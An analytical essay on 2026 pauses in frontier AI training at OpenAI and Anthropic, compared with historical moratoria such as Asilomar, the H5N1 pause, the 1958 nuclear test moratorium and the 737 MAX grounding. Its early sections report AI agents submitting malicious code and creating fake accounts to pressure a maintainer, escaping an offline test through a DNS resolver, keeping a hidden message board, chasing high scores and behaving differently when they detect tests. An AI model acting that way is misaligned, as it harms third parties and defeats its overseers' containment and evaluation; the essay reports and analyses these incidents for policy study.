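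Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for "several weeks" after two incidents that came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, during a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic said Mythos had kept believing it was in a simulation despite seeing evidence that it wasn't.

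Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work, but the pause didn't cause that shift, which had begun in April.

There is some outside evidence on whether Claude's behaviour has improved since. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less when the institute replayed the scenario, but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, and nobody has separated the effect of the pause from that of other changes between models.

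Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies needed to use the time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed missing to him.

### The employees' letter

After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

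The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not say when anyone should use them. That made the letter easier to sign than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which had specified a starting date and a minimum length for a pause. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, the public debate then moved to when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense. News of the agents' hidden message board alarmed many participants in the debate.

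Roon, a commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the summer's training pauses were a success for the letter, and added that next time the companies should slow down "proactively". The letter's influence is difficult to confirm, since both companies had incidents to deal with regardless of whether their employees signed it. Pachocki did draw a connection, telling reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such slowdowns between companies and countries.

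### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which he warned against treating as one company's failure because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

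Amodei's central claim was that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to advance alignment. He based this on the argument that current models are worth studying, and didn't calculate how much the risk would fall. He was also describing a coordinated slowdown, in which no careful company loses its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead. A year is 26 times as long as OpenAI's first pause, so even if he is right, his claim is weak support for the delays that companies had taken by then.

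Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's proposal the same day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already objected to slowing down. Musk and Hassabis committed themselves to very little by agreeing publicly, because the proposal depended on coordination that nobody had yet arranged.

President Trump sided with Huang. Later that month he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In his view, those calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

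### OpenAI's second pause

Eight days after Amodei's essay, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet during an information-search test that it was supposed to take offline. It found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that converts web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the safeguards OpenAI announced in August were insufficient.

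This is the best available evidence about the first pause, and it is discouraging. OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks and spent several more weeks on security without closing this route. Asking a chatbot questions is much less harmful than attacking a company, so the new controls may still have reduced the damage. But the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't responded to questions about that when Kahn wrote.

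The second stop was broader than the first. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own system again to look for other gaps. It expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company announced the pause on 25 September and the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so an outsider following its announcements would have thought the pause lasted four weeks. By the time it announced the restart, OpenAI had tightened security and barred the models in training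 from the internet.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, when part of it had already passed. The company was no longer bound by its earlier promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. It had withdrawn that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

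He gave better security and alignment as his reasons and said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, there were rumours the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them when Nolan wrote.

The company is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They come mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Dozens of their colleagues had moved indefinitely in earlier months. These transfers could easily matter more than the six weeks, because these employees can keep working on safety after pretraining starts.

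Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later than they otherwise would. The two estimates are compatible because Amodei is describing when Anthropic's next model will be ready, while Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous. The next model could be five weeks late but so much better than planned that dangerous capabilities are hardly delayed.

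Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it limited internal use of one model while it did more testing. It kept all its existing models on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

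### Does a delay suit the leader?

Anthropic's announcement drew suspicion as well as praise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on later training anyway, which would make the "pause" a normal gap between two runs. Another replied that faking such a public commitment would be egregious and that an insider would probably reveal it. A third thought Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain unless superintelligence were only a few months away.

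Anthropic had released four models between September and early November, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't settle it, because release dates don't show when pretraining runs began or ended. It would be odd, though, to move more than 100 people out of the teams that build models just to present a normal gap as a pause, and RogerDearnaley counts the move among several costly steps.

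A more serious doubt is that slowing down may be good strategy for the leading company. Anthropic's models held the record on Epoch AI's index in November, and OpenAI had already lost time to its own safety problems. RogerDearnaley, who defends Anthropic, thinks its aims call for a speed that is "neither too fast, nor slower than everyone else". A sceptic could use the same words to explain why Anthropic slowed down when it did. If Congress then passed the speed limits Amodei wants, they would also make it harder for rivals to overtake Anthropic.

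In September, Nolan had described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That was about twice their rise in the first minutes of trading. But The Record reported that Anthropic also published new cryptography results from its AI that day, so investors had more than one reason to buy.

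Many safety campaigners remain unconvinced by Anthropic in general. A few days before the company went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Mowshowitz calls even the safety standard Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate".

A delay can benefit a company and still make the world safer, but the commercial motive makes it harder to predict what Anthropic would do if it were behind, or if a delay meant losing its lead.

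### What outsiders have confirmed

Outside researchers have confirmed much more about the incidents than about the pauses. Transluce traced some of the agents' activity without OpenAI's help. Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, found that the agents were trying to get a high score, and saw no sign of a longer-term scheme. METR agreed to review the incidents at both companies.

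The public mostly has to take the company's word for how long each pause lasts and what it covers. Outsiders can check these claims if a company gives them access. METR, for example, used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress of that kind as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Embedded evaluators could similarly check whether pretraining really waits until January.

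### Planned and forced delays

| Delay | What stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public release | About 7 months | Planned testing |
| Mythos, April 2026 | General release | About 2 months | Planned, because of hacking ability |
| Commerce Department, June | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Forced by the government |
| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks | Forced by an incident |
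| OpenAI's Astra, August | Work that didn't meet new security rules | About 4 weeks | Required by its own framework |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Forced by incidents |
| OpenAI, September | All use of its most capable models | 11 days | Forced by an incident |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Planned |

The planned delays were longer, perhaps because a company that chooses when to delay can also arrange for other work to continue. OpenAI's September pause was the shortest and stopped the most work. None of the others came close to halting all of a company's research, and most blocked either a release or one kind of training.

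Forced pauses have had narrower aims, such as closing the hole through which an agent escaped, which makes failure visible, as it was at OpenAI in September. Anthropic's aim of holding itself to a "higher standard of safety" is more ambitious, and outsiders will find it much harder to judge in January whether the company has met it. If the delay ends on time and nothing goes wrong, the work may have succeeded, or the six weeks may have made no difference.

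It is also hard to tell whether rivals used the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents in the same month and probably overlapped, in which case neither company gained much on the other. Three companies released models between September and November, but they would probably have done so anyway, because developers spend months on a model before releasing it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the month of OpenAI's second pause. Moonshot released a stronger Kimi model in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when Anthropic should have been starting its postponed run. A rival that used Anthropic's delay to start a larger training run in December would have little to show for it until well into 2027.

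RogerDearnaley believes that OpenAI lost about as much time this autumn as Anthropic is giving up, which looks roughly plausible. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and the restrictions on Astra and the postponed reinforcement learning run must have delayed it further. So the two leaders may have slowed by similar amounts without any agreement, though largely by accident. Each delay was also shorter than the few months that usually separate the two companies.

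## What short moratoria achieved in other fields

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work several times, often for longer than they planned. A 60-day pause in bird flu research lasted a year, and a one-year halt to nuclear tests lasted nearly three. The precedent people cite most often is the pause in genetic engineering that began in 1974.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off some of his own work with DNA from a tumour virus because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into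 the risks. Berg chaired the resulting committee.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Scientists could go ahead with other experiments on animal DNA, but the group wanted them to think carefully first.

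The letter set no end date for the pause, which would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on a potential danger, with almost no experimental evidence. They included Cohen and Boyer, who were leaders in the work the pause covered. The 2023 letter on AI had much less support from leaders in the work it asked to pause.

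Researchers universally observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They did so even though many scientists protested and any competent laboratory could have ignored the request. Researchers probably had little to gain from cheating, since biologists usually have to publish a result to get credit for it.

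*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how three working groups used the time to assess the hazards of different kinds of DNA. In October 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, set up a committee to write rules. About 150 people then met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the levels of precaution.

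| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
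| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Experiment deferred |

The participants' most useful idea was to weaken the bacteria so that they couldn't live outside the laboratory. Good laboratory habits make an escape less likely, and a weakened strain does little harm if it escapes anyway. Berg and colleagues thought such strains could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

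NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976. They kept four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and added three levels of biological containment for the bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, the guidelines allowed an average of only one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm that the bacteria met this limit by feeding them to animals.

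The pause lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or almost 23 months if it ended with the NIH guidelines. The second count is arguably fairer because some of the experiments approved at Asilomar needed weakened bacteria that didn't exist yet. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". He therefore issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental review that the law arguably required, and opponents of the research later sued.

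### How the rules loosened

Within six months the NIH guidelines needed revising. The molecular biologists who wrote them hadn't consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules, and a new version took 30 months of hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines were practically frozen while the science kept expanding.

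The revised NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and included a way to make further changes. NIH then loosened the remaining restrictions quickly (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). It lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the *E. coli* strain K-12, which was used in about 80% of all studies. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

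Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, although members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. Practice still changed, because most companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and the graded system of safety rules stayed in use after the pause ended. NIH took longer to correct its guidelines than it had taken to write them, so safety rules for a fast-moving field need a revision procedure from the start.

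### Is Asilomar overrated?

Many scientists remember all this as a triumph. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it "a remarkable success story" that led to human insulin, vaccines and much else. The pause shows that researchers can stop, agree on precautions and start again without crippling their field. But Imperiale and Casadevall also think the original fears were greatly overstated. If they are right, there may have been no disaster to prevent, so the pause can't show that a few months of caution prevent one.

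Several historians doubt that the 1975 Asilomar conference makes a good model. Luis Campos, who helped organise a 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Connecticut Public (2025) that the conference had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation of this kind may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually bred distrust.

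Part of the complaint concerns the scientists' motives. Lawyers at the conference warned them that if they didn't take the lead, less sympathetic people would step in, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Shortly before the conference, he was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) that if this had come out, the scientists' efforts would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

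The other complaint about Asilomar is that its agenda was too narrow. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, calls the conference "an inherently political event" whose organisers had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Charles Weiner, another historian, wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends", according to GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food. The omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a huge secret bioweapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, so even a pause that everyone observed included people who were hiding dangerous work.

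These criticisms are largely right, but the narrow agenda probably also made it possible to reach an agreement in four days. The participants only had to decide which precautions an experiment needed, not who should profit from genetic engineering or what people should use it for. When about 300 people met for the anniversary in 2025 with a much wider agenda, they produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those present, but no common position.

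A company securing and testing one AI model has a similarly narrow job, so the Asilomar approach might suit it. The approach suits a handoff to AI systems much less well, because that decision is about goals as well as methods, and the people it affects would have good reason to want a say.

Wider public involvement doesn't necessarily stop research either. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings on recombinant DNA, where one protest sign read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that a board of citizens then spent months writing local rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Scheffler argues that local regulation helped make commercial biotechnology possible around Boston, which now has the industry's densest cluster of companies.

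### Bird flu

In late 2011 two laboratories were about to publish studies of H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had changed the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the scientists and journals to remove some details, an unprecedented request that many researchers saw as a threat to academic freedom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

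On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop H5N1 transmission research for 60 days so that other experts could discuss it. They also wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the work to the public and to let governments and funders review their policies. They ended the moratorium on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (Science News, 2013) reports that the pause ran over because the issues were complicated. Governments also had no particular reason to meet a deadline set by 40 scientists.

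The scientists did settle whether to publish. When the pause began, Grady (2012) reported in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that the journals planned to leave out the sensitive details. By June 2012, after much debate, they had published them. The moratorium therefore stopped new experiments while the results of the old ones spread. One result was that the virus needed only nine mutations to spread easily among ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. An AI company could make the same mistake if it stopped training but let others copy the model or method that had worried it.

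The moratorium left the question of safe conditions partly open. The same 40 researchers who had stopped the work decided to resume it, and they endorsed resumption only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues. In their letter, they described the moratorium's aims as met in some countries and "close to being met in others" (MDedge, *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, 2013). The United States still hadn't decided what to do about the research it funded. Kawaoka was judging his own work when he argued, perhaps rightly, that the greater risk was "not doing research" (Live Science, *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*, 2013).

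The US government imposed a second, much longer pause less than two years later. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such studies to stop. The funding pause was to last until the government had a new policy for deciding which studies to support.

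The US funding pause lasted 38 months, until 19 December 2017. During that time, consultants assessed the risks and benefits, and the biosecurity board held public meetings and made recommendations. The new policy required an extra review before the Department of Health and Human Services could fund the riskiest projects. The policy changed practice more formally than the researchers' own moratorium had, but neither the pause nor the policy covered work funded privately or by other governments.

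### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, and atmospheric tests down to one kiloton. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

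All three countries hurried through their last tests that autumn. They then stopped for almost 34 months while diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. The talks stalled over inspections. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to check whether they were earthquakes or bombs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected spying, and later admitted that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The three powers came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

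Nobody could enforce the moratorium. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing, and the Soviet military also wanted to resume. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the surface nuclear testing moves underground* (2023) recounts that the Kremlin announced on 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would test again. The next day it began an extensive series of tests, which it must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States was testing underground again within about two weeks. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that by early 1962 President Kennedy wanted any new agreement to include inspections for secret test preparations as well as for tests.

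The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly all in the 16 months after the moratorium ended. Before the moratorium, the three countries had averaged about 3.3 atmospheric tests a month. At that rate, they would have carried out about 110 tests during the moratorium and 53 in the following 16 months, or 163 in total. The actual number was higher, so the superpowers seem to have made up for all the tests they had missed. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests, but it is the clearest example of an overhang among these cases.

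The moratorium still contributed to the treaty that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but avoids the argument about inspections by allowing them underground. American negotiators had first raised such a ban in 1959, so much of the negotiating work was done before the moratorium collapsed. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis and another two years to turn that work into a treaty. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric testing, but they went on developing weapons through underground tests, and France and China continued testing in the open air for years.

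Answering the technical question took one summer in 1958, but the political question was still only half answered five years later. Negotiations with China during a pause could easily follow the same pattern. The years of talks also gave each side time to prepare for a fast restart, which is a reason for any inspections to cover data centres, chips and plans for training runs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

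The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX comes closest to AI in the money at stake. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software responding to a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and other regulators followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the last to ground it, on 13 March, three days after the crash.

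The FAA set no end date for the grounding. Boeing had to convince the agency that the plane was safe, and repeatedly predicted that it would return to service sooner than it did. Engineers rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also required changes to the wiring, new training for pilots, and a test flight of each stored plane before it carried passengers. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators took two months longer, and Chinese airlines didn't fly the plane commercially again until January 2023.

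Boeing lost around $20 billion from the grounding of the 737 MAX, while its main rival, Airbus, kept selling planes. A voluntary pause would hardly have lasted 20 months under those conditions. The grounding did because regulators could forbid the flights, and an airline can't secretly fly passengers in a grounded plane. Boeing could still build the planes, however, and had about 400 undelivered by the time it suspended production in January 2020. A pause on releasing AI models has the same gap, since companies could keep developing models while barred from releasing them.

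Investigators also knew which software had failed, and engineers could test the repair, which made the FAA's condition for resuming flights workable. But this didn't guarantee that Boeing had become a safer company. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because of an unrelated manufacturing fault, and the FAA grounded many planes of that type for about three weeks.

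### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural organisms use only one form of each. Biologists may one day be able to build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not stop it. In December 2024, 38 experts called for a halt to research aimed at making one, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024).

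The result is an informal norm with no end date or enforcement, though people sometimes call it a moratorium. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that nobody is known to be working on a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China had funded projects in this area, some as recently as 2019. A UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a biosecurity expert said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't already imposed one. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was still recommending that scientists and funders negotiate voluntary commitments.

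*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away, so researchers give up very little by agreeing not to make it. They find it harder to agree on which earlier steps to forbid. Drugs made from mirror-image molecules could last longer, and some biologists want to build ordinary cells from scratch, but progress on both would make a mirror cell easier to build. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made some of a mirror cell's basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

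Biologists are trying to stop work on mirror bacteria while the danger is still hypothetical and nobody has much invested in the work, rather than saving a pause for the threshold. The effort seems to be working so far, but it has hardly been tested, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium.

### What made stopping easier

| Case | Planned length | Actual length | Who had to stop | Money at stake | Main task |
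|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Not set | 7 or 23 months | Molecular biologists | Little at first | Match precautions to risks |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | 40 researchers and their teams | Little | Explain the work and review the rules |
| US virus funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 38 months | Laboratories with federal money | Little | Write a policy for risky studies |
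| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year | 34 months | Three governments | Little, but high military stakes | Agree on a treaty and inspections |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Until regulators approved | 20 months in the US | One manufacturer and its airlines | Very high | Repair known faults |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Not set | Continuing | Few laboratories, none known to be trying | Little so far | Decide which research to forbid |
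| AI safety buffer | A few months | Untried at that length | A handful of companies | Very high | Secure, test and align a new model |

A moratorium is easier to keep when fewer groups take part. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or 59%. Fifty laboratories would each need to be about 99% reliable to have the same chance. This would make a pause easier to keep in AI, since few companies can train a frontier model. But each of those companies has far more to gain by breaking its promise than a biologist had in 1974, and if one did, the others would probably follow.

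Low commercial stakes helped all the voluntary pauses in biology. Competing companies did not voluntarily give up large revenues for months in any of these cases, and the only pause that cost a company billions was compulsory. NIH could also withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its guidelines, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI and want a return.

Cobb thinks societies have to debate a technology before it reaches the market, and he wrote in September 2025 that it was already too late to do much to restrict AI. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training within a year. But the pauses were brief and mostly came after something had gone wrong, which is consistent with his view that little happens until the harm is hard to ignore.

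People also have to be able to finish the task. Asilomar's participants could specify a bacterium that was very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and researchers could then measure whether they had made one. Securing an AI model's weights is somewhat similar. Alignment is different because nobody has an equivalent of the one-in-100-million standard, and an AI model, unlike a bacterium, may behave differently when it detects a test. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria without making them useless for research, whereas AI companies want the abilities that make their models dangerous.

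Biologists learned most of what they know about the risks of recombinant DNA after the pause. They resumed work under strict precautions, saw little harm, and relaxed the rules over the next six years. An AI company could copy this by allowing a new model to do more only as evidence accumulates. But if the company has misjudged the model and hands AI research over to the model after four months, it may not have six years to correct the mistake.

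## How a pause ends, and who decides

Boeing needed a regulator's consent before the 737 MAX could fly again, but the bird flu researchers ended their moratorium themselves. AI companies have so far also ended their voluntary pauses themselves. Critics say this makes a brief pause a formality, because the company sets the end date in advance, judges the evidence even though it profits from resuming, and would resume whatever it found.

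### The rubber-stamp charge

This criticism predates the pauses. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe wrote that responsible scaling policies helped companies "safety-wash" the building of ever larger models. If a company publishes conditions for continuing, people conclude that there is an acceptable way to continue, and it becomes harder to argue for stopping. One commenter, who didn't fully agree, wrote that a company like Anthropic, which had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, has a strong financial incentive to decide that its model hasn't reached the level at which it must hold back.

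Leahy and Gabe also accused the policies' supporters of lying about their real beliefs. Other commenters reasonably objected that someone can want a complete stop and still campaign for a weaker policy with a better chance of success.

By the autumn of 2026 the critics had more evidence. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause if it couldn't control a model, and Karpf expected it to revise its newer proposals too if they got in its way. *The Voluntary Brake*, a Substack essay about the withdrawn promise, argues that even good people can fail this way when they respond rationally to incentives that punish restraint.

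So the charge doesn't depend on bad faith. Suppose a sincere company stops for two months because it could withstand a delay that long. It designs the tests, interprets the results, and retrains the model if it fails. Once the model passes, the company goes ahead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether it can build AI safely, but the people who would have to change their minds have built a company on that belief. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the belief more than he argues for it. The company in this example then resumes with a reputation for caution. If that reputation makes governments less likely to demand a longer stop, a ceremonial pause is worse than none.

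Two OpenAI pauses since July show that findings can extend a pause. The company kept its largest training run on hold after the first one ended, and it ended the September pause only once it had closed the gap it had found. But OpenAI judged the findings itself both times, and neither pause lasted long enough to make it lose the race.

### A date or a condition

A fixed date is easy for outsiders to understand. Investors can estimate the lost revenue, and a rival that has also agreed to pause knows when its obligation ends. Everyone can see whether the company restarts early. But the pause ends on the same day whether auditors have found nothing or a model working against its developers. Anyone inside the company who wants to resume only has to prolong the debate until then.

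A resumption condition makes the length of the pause depend on the results, which is the main reason to prefer one. But a company that wants to resume can manipulate the condition by choosing easy tests or by reinterpreting it once the results are known. A very strict condition, such as proof that a model will never scheme, may be impossible for any developer to meet.

Conditions can also be too vague to act on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do. He therefore doubts that they would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an immediate one. He proposes that a leading company stop capability research on its own, define the pause to fit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. The company would resume training if its competitors didn't follow.

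Irving's condition for resuming concerns rivals, not safety. It limits what the pausing company loses and gives rivals a reason to join the pause, but a company that followed it might restart with a model it knew to be dangerous. A company that sets conditions about both rivals and safety has to say beforehand which takes precedence if they conflict.

Bostrom and wolajacy worry that a pause might never end. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long pause is unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology with such large benefits. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She is almost certainly right about a single company with a lead of a few months, since its investors and rivals will press it to resume. The worry applies more strongly to an international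 ban, because no competitor is left to force a restart.

### Combining the two

A company or a law can combine a date with a condition for ending a pause. The versions differ mostly in what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be after only a few months.

| How the pause ends | Good results | Bad results | Unclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Work resumes on the date | Work resumes on the date | Work resumes on the date |
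| Condition judged by the company | Work resumes early | The stop continues | The company decides |
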